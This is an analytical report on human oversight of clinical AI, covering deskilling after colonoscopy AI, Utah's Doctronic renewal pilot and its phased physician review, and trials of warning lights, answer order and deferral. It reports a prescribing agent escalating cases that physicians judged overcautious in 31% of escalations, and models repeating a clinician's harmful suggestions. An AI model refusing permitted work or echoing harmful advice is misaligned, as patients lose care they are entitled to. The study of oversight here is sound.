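Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in about the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each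 of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suspect that regular help from AI leaves doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

The result could reflect differences between the patients in the two periods. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more often male, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

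The centers' workload also rose, from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program at the start of 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), thinks this increase could account for the lower detection rate. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, he also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests that they may have behaved differently when the AI was off. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

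Another result from the same centers strengthens Osmani's case. On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. The difference could be chance, but if dependence on AI fully explained the decline, detection with AI should at least have matched the old rate. Busier clinics or different patients could have lowered detection on all days. Budzyń and colleagues argue from the same numbers that randomized trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it. In a later reply to letters, they described their study as hypothesis-generating.

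A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, while the Polish study counted patients with an adenoma, so the table's figures are best compared within each row.

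| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the margin of error rules out a relative loss as large as the Polish one, but not a small loss. The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the practice all seven gained over the years of the trial could have hidden a loss.

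The trial also differs from an exact replication because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether in the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found better results in later colonoscopies among those who had trained with AI.

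### What may carry over to clinical agents

The colonoscopy studies concerned approved imaging devices, not note-writing scribes or agents that prepare orders. Finding a polyp takes continuous visual attention, which may decline faster than knowledge of drug doses, so it can't be assumed that doctors who use a scribe will lose a fifth of some other ability. The studies do show that even an approved device can work well when it is on and still affect how doctors perform when it is off.

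A similar loss of skill would be harder to detect among clinicians who review an agent's work. Colonoscopy has a standard measure of detection, but few clinics measure how often a doctor notices a missing blood test. The doctor may also rarely do the whole task alone. A doctor who has not calculated a blood thinner dose in a year might become slower at it and worse at recognizing a wrong dose, although the colonoscopy studies did not test this.

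The design of the tool may matter more for skill than the presence of AI. At Penda, among clinicians who could see the alerts, the share of visits in which the first check of at least one part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35%. Among the others, it stayed at 45% to 50%. The clinicians who saw the alerts seem to have learned to avoid the mistakes, or at least the alerts. They made each decision themselves before getting feedback. A clinician who only approves drafts gets much less of this practice.

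Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the Polish study's title, argue that losing practice at one task is not harmful in itself if doctors turn their attention to something more useful. They consider it unsafe when a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend separately measuring performance with and without AI, and scheduling regular work with the AI off. A clinic that uses an inbox drafter could follow this advice by having doctors write some replies from scratch.

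### What incident reports can reveal

In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and hospitals have a similar duty for deaths and serious injuries. These duties do not cover non-device software. Other rules depend on the harm instead of the product. Many states require hospitals to report certain serious events, such as a death from a medication error, but the report may omit the fact that an AI system drafted the order. Hospitals can also voluntarily send confidential reports to patient safety organizations. Doctronic's agreement with Utah requires it to give the state monthly counts of adverse events.

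Any Penda staff member can report a safety concern through an internal system. During the 2025 comparison, staff filed 12 reports, seven about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the other group. One concerned an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending that the clinician reassess the infant's breathing and give oxygen. Investigators could not tell whether the clinician saw the alerts, because the software did not yet record acknowledgments and was not displaying red alerts reliably. In another case, a clinician gave a woman in early pregnancy a drug that is unsafe at that stage, and AI Consult failed to suggest a safer one.

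Reports like these can expose failures that don't show up in an error rate. In the infant's case, the model's advice was right, so a test of that advice would have counted the case as a success, even though the display that should have delivered it was unreliable.

Incident reports are much less useful for showing that a system is safe. Penda found no case in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm, but its staff filed only 12 reports during a period when physicians reviewing the records found treatment errors in about half of the visits they rated. Most of those errors probably did little damage, but the contrast shows how few of them get reported. If staff reported one in every 20 harms that an AI system caused, 14 patients could be harmed and there would still be about an even chance that nobody had filed a report.

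Staff may report a harm without recognizing that the AI contributed to it. Once a doctor has signed a note, an AI error in it looks like the doctor's own. To trace the cause, an investigator needs the original draft, the signed version and a log of what appeared on the screen. A hospital that deletes drafts after signing cannot trace the cause this way, even if its staff report every injury.

### What clinicians say about their own checking

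Surveys make AI tools look better than records do. Of the 57 Penda clinicians with AI Consult, 36 answered a survey. All 36 said it improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. Some were also wary, and one wrote that the tool "improves quality but also can mislead." At the time, clinicians with the tool were still leaving red warnings unresolved in about a fifth of visits, though they may have had good reasons in some cases.

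The Penda survey covered whether the tool was useful, but not how clinicians checked its advice. The survey of British general practitioners who use AI scribes came closer to measuring checking, because respondents reported how much of the documentation they corrected, although their answers could not be compared with the drafts. Penda had the records for such a comparison, but its survey was anonymous, so nobody could match clinicians' answers to the alerts they had dismissed.

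## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewal

Doctronic's agent in Utah renews prescriptions itself, whereas AI Consult only advised Penda's clinicians. In the later stages of the trial, the agent may send renewals to a pharmacy before any clinician has seen them. It works under an agreement with the state and without clearance as a medical device. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* is the actual contract, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The service launched in January 2026.

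### From the request to the pharmacy

The contract includes Doctronic's proposal, which describes each step. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification company, then photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. Software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label matches the patient's. If it can't, the agent declines the request and gives the patient a technical support address.

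The agent then looks up the patient in Surescripts. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a Utah-licensed physician.

The interview has eight parts. The agent confirms how the patient takes the drug, what it is for and whether it is working. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and supplements, related symptoms, and recent changes in health, including whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests. It then applies clinical guidelines and either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or escalates the case. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI system generated the renewal, and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

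The agent may renew only the drugs on a list attached to the contract. The list originally had 192 entries. The agent may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of refills, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video. Most of the drugs treat long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but the list also includes the blood thinner apixaban, a cough medicine, and methylprednisolone, a steroid that doctors often prescribe in short courses.

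### The rules Utah set aside

Utah allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, so the state had to suspend some rules for the trial. For the 12 months of the contract, the Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to take action against Doctronic for letting software authorize renewals. It also relaxed the telehealth rules, mostly by accepting the agent's interview and escalation process in place of a human provider's duties. One change exempts the agent from keeping medical records and making them available to patients.

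A licensed physician's name still appears on every renewal. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says this puts an accountable practitioner behind every order and that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". But under the Doctronic contract, the Division will not enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Once physicians stop approving renewals in advance, the named prescriber may therefore face no professional discipline for a renewal they never saw.

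Patients keep the right to sue, but Doctronic's public terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. The FAQ now states that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and that they must either carry insurance against AI-related malpractice or have the means to pay claims.

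### Three stages of review

The signed protocol reduces human review in three steps:

- Phase one: a physician reviews every decision for the first 250 patients before the renewal goes to the pharmacy.
- Phase two: physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the fact.
- Phase three: physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic also analyzes escalated cases every quarter and the whole system every year.

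The protocol lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no score that the agent has to reach.

The state has since changed the rule for leaving phase one. According to the FAQ, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the Office must still approve the move. This improves on the old rule, under which 250 renewals made up mostly of blood-pressure and allergy tablets could have allowed the agent to renew blood thinners on its own. The original list sorts the drugs into nine classes, so if the Office uses the same ones, physicians will check 2,250 renewals before every class has advanced. But the 250 renewals in a class could include very few of its riskiest drug. They may also come from far fewer than 250 people, since many patients return for a second or third prescription, according to Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle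 in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

Accounts of phase two differ. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in that phase. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, says that physicians check 250 renewals per drug class and that sampling of about 10% follows directly. Neither mentions a period in which physicians review every renewal after the fact. The signed protocol requires that review, state officials described phase two in similar terms in April 2026, and the FAQ does not list removing the review among the changes to the contract. The full review therefore probably still applies.

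The trial was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare reported its early results. According to the FAQ, the Doctronic pilot's term ends in October 2026. The FAQ mentions no extension, though the Office can grant one.

### Results from the first five months

The state published its first data in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. Overall, the first or second physician found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate.

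The 97% figure is generous. Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician accepted 91, and the second accepted six of the remaining nine. As Fierce Healthcare describes the process, only the disputed cases received a second opinion, so second opinions could only raise the figure. A second physician might have objected to some of the 91. In the last three cases, neither physician was satisfied with the information the agent had gathered. These renewals weren't necessarily dangerous, since a missing test result often turns out to be normal, but in phase three the agent would send most renewals like them without anyone checking.

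Physicians agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the other 31% too cautious. Across recommendations and escalations, the first physician agreed with the agent in about 85% of cases. The Office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and wrote that it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does, the phase one results will be from a more cautious agent than the one patients are using.

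Neither outlet gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The margin of error around the 91% depends on that number. With 250 requests, the agent would have recommended 180 renewals, and the margin would run from about 86% to 95%. With 100 requests, it would run from 82% to 96%.

### What agreement between doctors and the agent can show

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal from information the agent had collected. If the agent did not ask about a recent hospital stay, the physician usually would not know about it either. The physician could then agree with the agent on a renewal that a doctor with the full record would refuse.

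Agreement also rises when reviewers pay less attention. Suppose an agent recommends 1,000 renewals, 20 of them dangerous. Physicians who catch 12 of the dangerous ones and approve everything else agree with the agent 98.8% of the time, compared with 100% for physicians who approve everything without reading it. A high agreement rate could therefore mean the agent is good or that its reviewers defer to it.

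Doctronic's physicians evidently did not approve everything, because they wanted more information in 9% of the recommended renewals. As a share of the cases reviewed, they more often judged that the agent had been too careful. They may well be right, but that view also suits Doctronic, which charges patients for renewals ($4 each, according to Dinsmore). A more informative test would have outside physicians decide each case from the full health record before seeing the agent's recommendation. The Office has begun an independent review, but Fierce Healthcare reports no results from it.

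Evidence on harm is limited too. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians on a published risk scale, and none exceeded "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the Office thought these weaknesses posed little danger to typical users.

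The contract requires Doctronic to report harms "of which Participant becomes aware", but Doctronic may not hear of many. A patient who bleeds while taking a renewed blood thinner will probably go to a hospital, which may not know that an AI system renewed the drug. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't alert the doctor who wrote the original prescription. It does send the renewal to Surescripts, so that doctor could look it up there.

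### How many errors the reviews would find

If physicians check 250 renewals and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, each renewal has a 98.8% chance of being free of serious error, so the chance that all 250 are is 0.988²⁵⁰, or about 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean result less likely. Dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit.

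If the agent handled 10,000 renewals a month, a rate of 1.2% would mean 120 serious errors. The calculation also assumes that physicians recognize every serious error they see. If they recognized only 60%, the share of wrong heart readings that Swedish primary care doctors corrected, the upper limit would be 2%.

If physicians found no serious errors in another 1,000 renewals in phase two, the upper limit on the serious error rate would fall to 0.24%, or to 0.4% if physicians caught 60% of such errors. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, they would have to review about 3,000 renewals without finding a serious error, or 5,000 if they caught 60%.

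Phase three relies on sampling. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 renewals a month, one in 1,000 contains a serious error, physicians review 5%, and they catch 60% of the errors they see. The average number of errors they find in a month is:

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.3

The chance of finding at least one is 1 − e^−0.3, or about 26%. The table shows how that chance changes with the share of renewals that physicians review and their catch rate.

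| Share reviewed | Catch rate | Chance of finding any serious error in a month | Months for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 14% | 20 |
| 5% | 60% | 26% | 10 |
| 5% | 90% | 36% | 7 |
| 10% | 60% | 45% | 5 |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 4 |
| 100% | 60% | Over 99% | 1 |

If physicians reviewed 5% of renewals and caught 60% of the serious errors in them, they would find, on average, three of the roughly 100 serious errors the agent would make in ten months. If the service handled only 1,000 renewals a month, their monthly chance of finding any would fall to 3%. But if one renewal in 100 were seriously wrong and the service handled 10,000 a month, physicians reviewing 5% would have about a 95% chance of finding an error within a month.

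In phase three of Doctronic's protocol, pharmacists can still object, and another language model also evaluates every conversation. These checks may stop errors visible in the conversation or the prescription, but they are less likely to stop a renewal that looks correct because the patient never mentioned a failing kidney. The quarterly analysis of escalated cases can't find such a renewal either, because the agent didn't escalate it.

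### The medical board's demand for suspension

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, in which a clinician has to look for side effects and new drug interactions, check that the medicine still works and adjust the dose if necessary. The board warned that patients who keep refilling without these checks may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

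The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was approving every renewal in phase one, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the plan included many of their suggestions. They also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and that the board's role is advisory, but they invited the board to examine the trial's data. The board has since set up a working group on AI that meets regularly with the Office.

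The state's answer is reasonable for phase one if the reviewers are careful, but it works less well for the later phases. The agent is not allowed to change a dose, which prevents one kind of error. However, a patient who feels fine on a dose that is no longer suitable could have it renewed. Required clinician visits limit how long this can go on.

In a June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed that they were safe, effective and fair. It accepted that AI can help with routine administrative work. The College argued that agreement rates alone cannot establish safety, and wanted studies of whether the system misses important problems, wrongly approves or denies refills, or works less well for underserved patients. It also warned of automation bias. This bias can affect the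 physician review that the College wants to keep, so that review would not by itself make renewals safe.

### Health records and the comparison with ordinary renewals

Critics also objected that the agent doesn't have access to patients' full health records. The Office's May memorandum considered whether to require either access to the records or a free telehealth visit before any renewal, have Doctronic recommend these steps and document why a patient declined, or leave the rules unchanged. The Office chose to have the steps recommended but not required. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might exclude many of the people the service could help most.

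The memorandum defends this choice by comparing the agent with ordinary practice. Clinicians covering for colleagues often work through a queue of refill requests with little attention to recent tests or changes in the patient's health. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients the companies' doctors have never met. Most states let pharmacists give emergency refills without the prescriber's approval, and in Utah a pharmacist can supply 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed.

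This is a good argument against judging the agent by the standard of an ideal doctor with unlimited time. But the Office concedes that there is little national data on how closely clinicians review renewals, so nobody can yet say whether the agent is better or worse than the usual process. The comparison with pharmacists is also loose, because a pharmacist's emergency refill covers a gap until the prescriber is available, whereas the agent can renew a drug for 90 days. The Office also accepts that past records matter most for the long-term conditions this service treats.

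The Office also argues that full records would add little safety because the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, for which the same memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant, and chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug for which the Office proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The Office's other argument, that a physician already checks every renewal, is valid only during phase one.

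The memorandum proposed stricter rules for some drugs. Patients on certain blood thinners would get a first refill of only 30 days, see a physician at about 90 days, and then have a physician review twice a year. Long-term users of prednisone, a steroid, would see a physician at 60 days and every three months afterwards, and the agent could not renew short steroid courses by itself. The Office also wanted to take flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, off the list. The FAQ confirms that flecainide has been removed, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. The contract changes listed in the FAQ don't include the new schedules or the policy on health records.

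Refusing or delaying renewals can also harm patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but that includes people who can't afford the drug, and faster renewals wouldn't help them. When the Office reported on the first three months, it had no robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories.

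### First-time acne prescriptions and the FDA's position

In October 2026, Utah expanded beyond renewals with three new pilots, which cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually provide care without human review.

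Nolla Health runs the acne pilot. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes a process that takes 10 to 15 minutes. An adult patient verifies their identity, gives consent, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The software then produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. It may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must block or escalate patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding or have severe acne.

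| | Doctronic, as signed | Doctronic, as amended | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 100 patients, by two physicians |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | No change announced | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Sampled review | 5% to 10% a month | No change announced | 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect |
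| Requirement for advancing | Measures without pass marks | State approval | 95% agreement, no serious adverse events and state approval |

Nolla's software has a harder task than Doctronic's, because no doctor has diagnosed the patient beforehand. But a mistake with an acne cream will usually do much less harm than a mistake with a blood thinner, so reviewing fewer patients is easier to defend. If the first 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

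The 95% pass mark improves on Doctronic's protocol, but how strict it is depends on whether the state counts second opinions. Doctronic's first reviewers agreed with 91% of renewals, which would fail, while the 97% figure that includes second opinions would pass. Using two physicians should help if they work separately. If each independently caught 60% of errors, together they would catch 84%. In practice they may miss the same errors, and Skitka's pairs of students, who worked side by side, did no better than students working alone.

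The state also tightened the legal terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm from the AI system's output, and the Office reviews those terms before launch. Nolla is responsible for any federal permission it needs.

Utah can waive only its own rules, and according to the FAQ, the pilots don't affect the FDA's authority over devices. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story from July, reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene in Utah's program. That signal is not clearance, and the agency could change its mind. The signal also came before the acne pilot, in which Nolla's software analyzes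 photographs of a patient's face. Such analysis makes software a device, so Nolla has an even weaker claim than Doctronic to fall outside device rules.

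## Tests of different ways to arrange human oversight

Every renewal in Utah goes through the same stages of review, so the trial can't show which kind of review works best. Researchers have begun to compare arrangements directly, mostly with written cases and patient actors.

### A traffic light for doubtful advice

After their first trial showed that planted errors misled even doctors who had taken an AI course, Qazi and colleagues tested a warning system. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, 72 AI-trained physicians each worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of each recommendation,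 shown as a number and a red, orange or green light. The group that saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

The warnings probably help, but the benefit could be small. Planted errors lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points in the first trial, so a gain of 7.6 points would offset roughly half of such a loss, although the two trials used different models and participants. The same group received both the reminder and the light, so it is unclear which helped.

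According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to choose the color. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but short of 100%, and green at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT is right 90% of the time, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85%, so the light is red.

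The warning fails if all three models share an error. Ratings of 95%, 96% and 97% for a wrong diagnosis produce an orange light, and three ratings of 100% produce a green one. One dissenting model may not turn the light red either, because if the other two give 100%, the third has to give less than 70%. GPT-5.1 also rates advice from ChatGPT-5.1, so it may well repeat the original mistake. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, warn more generally that agreement among models is not a measure of quality.

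The light may have performed better in the trial than it would in a clinic, because the trial used deliberate errors. Other models may detect a planted error more easily than one that language models tend to make on their own.

### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

If an AI's draft anchors a doctor's judgment, having the doctor decide before seeing it should help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 US physicians and a customized version of GPT-4. In one group, physicians saw the AI's diagnoses and proposed next steps before giving their own. In the other, they answered first using ordinary reference sources, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers. In both groups, the system could also show where the two opinions agreed and differed, and critique each diagnosis.

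| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary sources | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians scored clearly higher with either AI arrangement than with ordinary sources. The three-point difference between the two arrangements could be due to chance, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that would most affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (margin of error 1.1 to 16).

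This result doesn't refute the idea of having physicians commit to an answer first. The AI was usually right, so physicians gained by following it closely. The researchers planted no errors, so the scores don't show how well either group would have resisted a bad recommendation. In the *Nature Medicine* dermatology experiment, physicians resisted the AI's suggestions less when they saw them before forming an opinion. Deciding first may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat when the AI is good but protect patients when it is wrong. That tradeoff would make sense for a new blood thinner prescription, but deciding first would probably waste time on a referral letter.

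The physicians who answered first scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after seeing the AI's opinion, and lower in 12.

The AI can also anchor on the doctor's opinion. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI answered first, even though the system had instructions to analyze the case independently. A doctor who answers first may therefore mistake a repetition of their own opinion for confirmation.

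*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in simulations with 61 published cases and 21 configurations of language models. Given an expert's reasoning, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. Given the reasoning of a simulated clinician who had missed the diagnosis, they included it 5.4 points less often and repeated some of that clinician's harmful suggestions, including 32.1% of those that physicians had judged potentially fatal. Keeping only the suggestions that came up in more than half of each case's 20 runs cut that figure to 5.3%.

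Running a model 20 times costs more, and the filter might discard a good idea that the model produces only occasionally. A simpler precaution is to have the doctor and the AI each complete an opinion before seeing the other's.

### An AI that takes the history and leaves the decision to a doctor

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version that takes the patient's history but may not give individual advice, including diagnoses and treatment recommendations. A second AI agent checks each reply for such advice and revises the reply if necessary. After the interview, AMIE writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care doctor later reads both alongside the full transcript,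 edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to withhold advice. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done each interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

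The raters judged the overall quality of the interviewer's and reviewer's combined work favorably in 68.3% of AMIE's cases, compared with 35.0% for the early-career doctors and 43.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. AMIE also covered 64% of the warning symptoms that the scenarios' writers considered important, while the doctors covered 40% and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants covered 52%.

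These gaps probably exaggerate AMIE's advantage. Doctors rarely interview patients by text while withholding their opinions, and the participants had no special training for it. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study likely underestimates clinicians.

Reviewing AMIE's work took doctors about 40% less time than conducting a whole text consultation. The consultation times came from an earlier study, and an ordinary visit might be quicker than a text consultation, so the saving in a real clinic is uncertain. The reviewers also found the work tiring, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

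The doctors' review added little that the raters could detect. Edits improved the diagnoses in only 6.7% of AMIE's cases and made them worse in 21.7%. The raters approved of the reviewer's decision in just half of the cases. Reviewers did better with invented details, which they consistently corrected, according to the researchers' reading of the edits. They could check those details against the transcript, but they had nothing on the screen to tell them whether a diagnosis was right. The raters may have disagreed with some good edits, since they didn't always agree with the reviewers about what a note is for.

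AMIE has since interviewed real patients under much closer supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 patients at a Boston clinic who used AMIE before an urgent care appointment. This version did suggest possible diagnoses. A doctor watched every conversation live and was told to interrupt if the patient was at risk, but never had to. With 100 patients, the true rate of interruptions could still be as high as 3%. The supervisors also spoke to each patient afterwards to correct any mistakes, so AMIE may have made mistakes even though no one interrupted. Live supervision is a cautious way to test a system, but it takes up a doctor's time for the entire conversation.

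### Withholding advice and explaining it

Many agents hand difficult cases to a clinician, on the assumption that the clinician will decide as well as they would have without the AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). They asked 259 hospital clinicians to treat patients in written cases of acute respiratory failure. Some clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For others, the system withheld the wrong ones and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician.

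| On conditions where the AI was mostly wrong | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician without AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI shows its prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI withholds its prediction | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped clinicians from giving the extra unneeded treatments, but they still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. When the AI showed no prediction for a condition, they may have taken this as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had confirmed in advance that it did not mean that. Clinicians who had used decision support at work before seemed to avoid this problem, but they also differed from the others in age and profession.

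The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so the system caught every wrong one, but a system in real use would miss some. An agent that escalates a case should therefore state what it has not assessed, and the clinic should test how its doctors handle escalated cases.

Explanations are an even less reliable safeguard. In Jabbour's earlier experiment, images showing what a model had relied on barely helped clinicians. In Chanda's experiment, physicians often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. Bokov and colleagues cite another study in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

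An AI's explanation can help if the doctor checks it against something the AI did not write. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors in Qazi's first trial. A woman had drooping eyelids, worsening weakness and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited a muscle test that was not in the case. A doctor who judged only whether the argument sounded plausible might have missed the error, but would have found it by looking for the test result.

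### Planted errors, second readers and limits on the agent

A clinic can measure how often its doctors catch errors by adding known errors to some drafts and intercepting any of these drafts that a doctor approves. This could also counter the loss of vigilance that AHRQ warns can occur when an AI system rarely makes mistakes. Airport security uses the same method, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage. The experiments by Qazi and Biro show that planted errors can measure how well doctors review drafts, but they did not test whether planting errors regularly improves doctors' reviewing.

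Measuring the catch rate precisely requires a fair number of planted errors. If doctors catch 18 of 30, the true rate could be from about 42% to 75%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%. The planted errors should include omissions, because otherwise doctors may become good at finding wrong doses but remain bad at noticing missing blood tests.

A second reader helps most if both doctors review each draft separately, but that doubles the work. One way to reduce the work is to call in a second doctor only when the first disagrees with the AI. Pozzi (2026) discusses a version of this proposal by Kempt and Nagel, who treat the AI as a second opinion. Suppose a doctor and an AI separately judge 100 renewal requests and disagree on 22. The second doctor then examines 22 cases instead of 100. If the first doctor and the AI are both wrong about four of the other cases, the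 second doctor won't see those errors. The method also stops working if the first doctor sees the AI's answer before deciding, because many useful disagreements will disappear.

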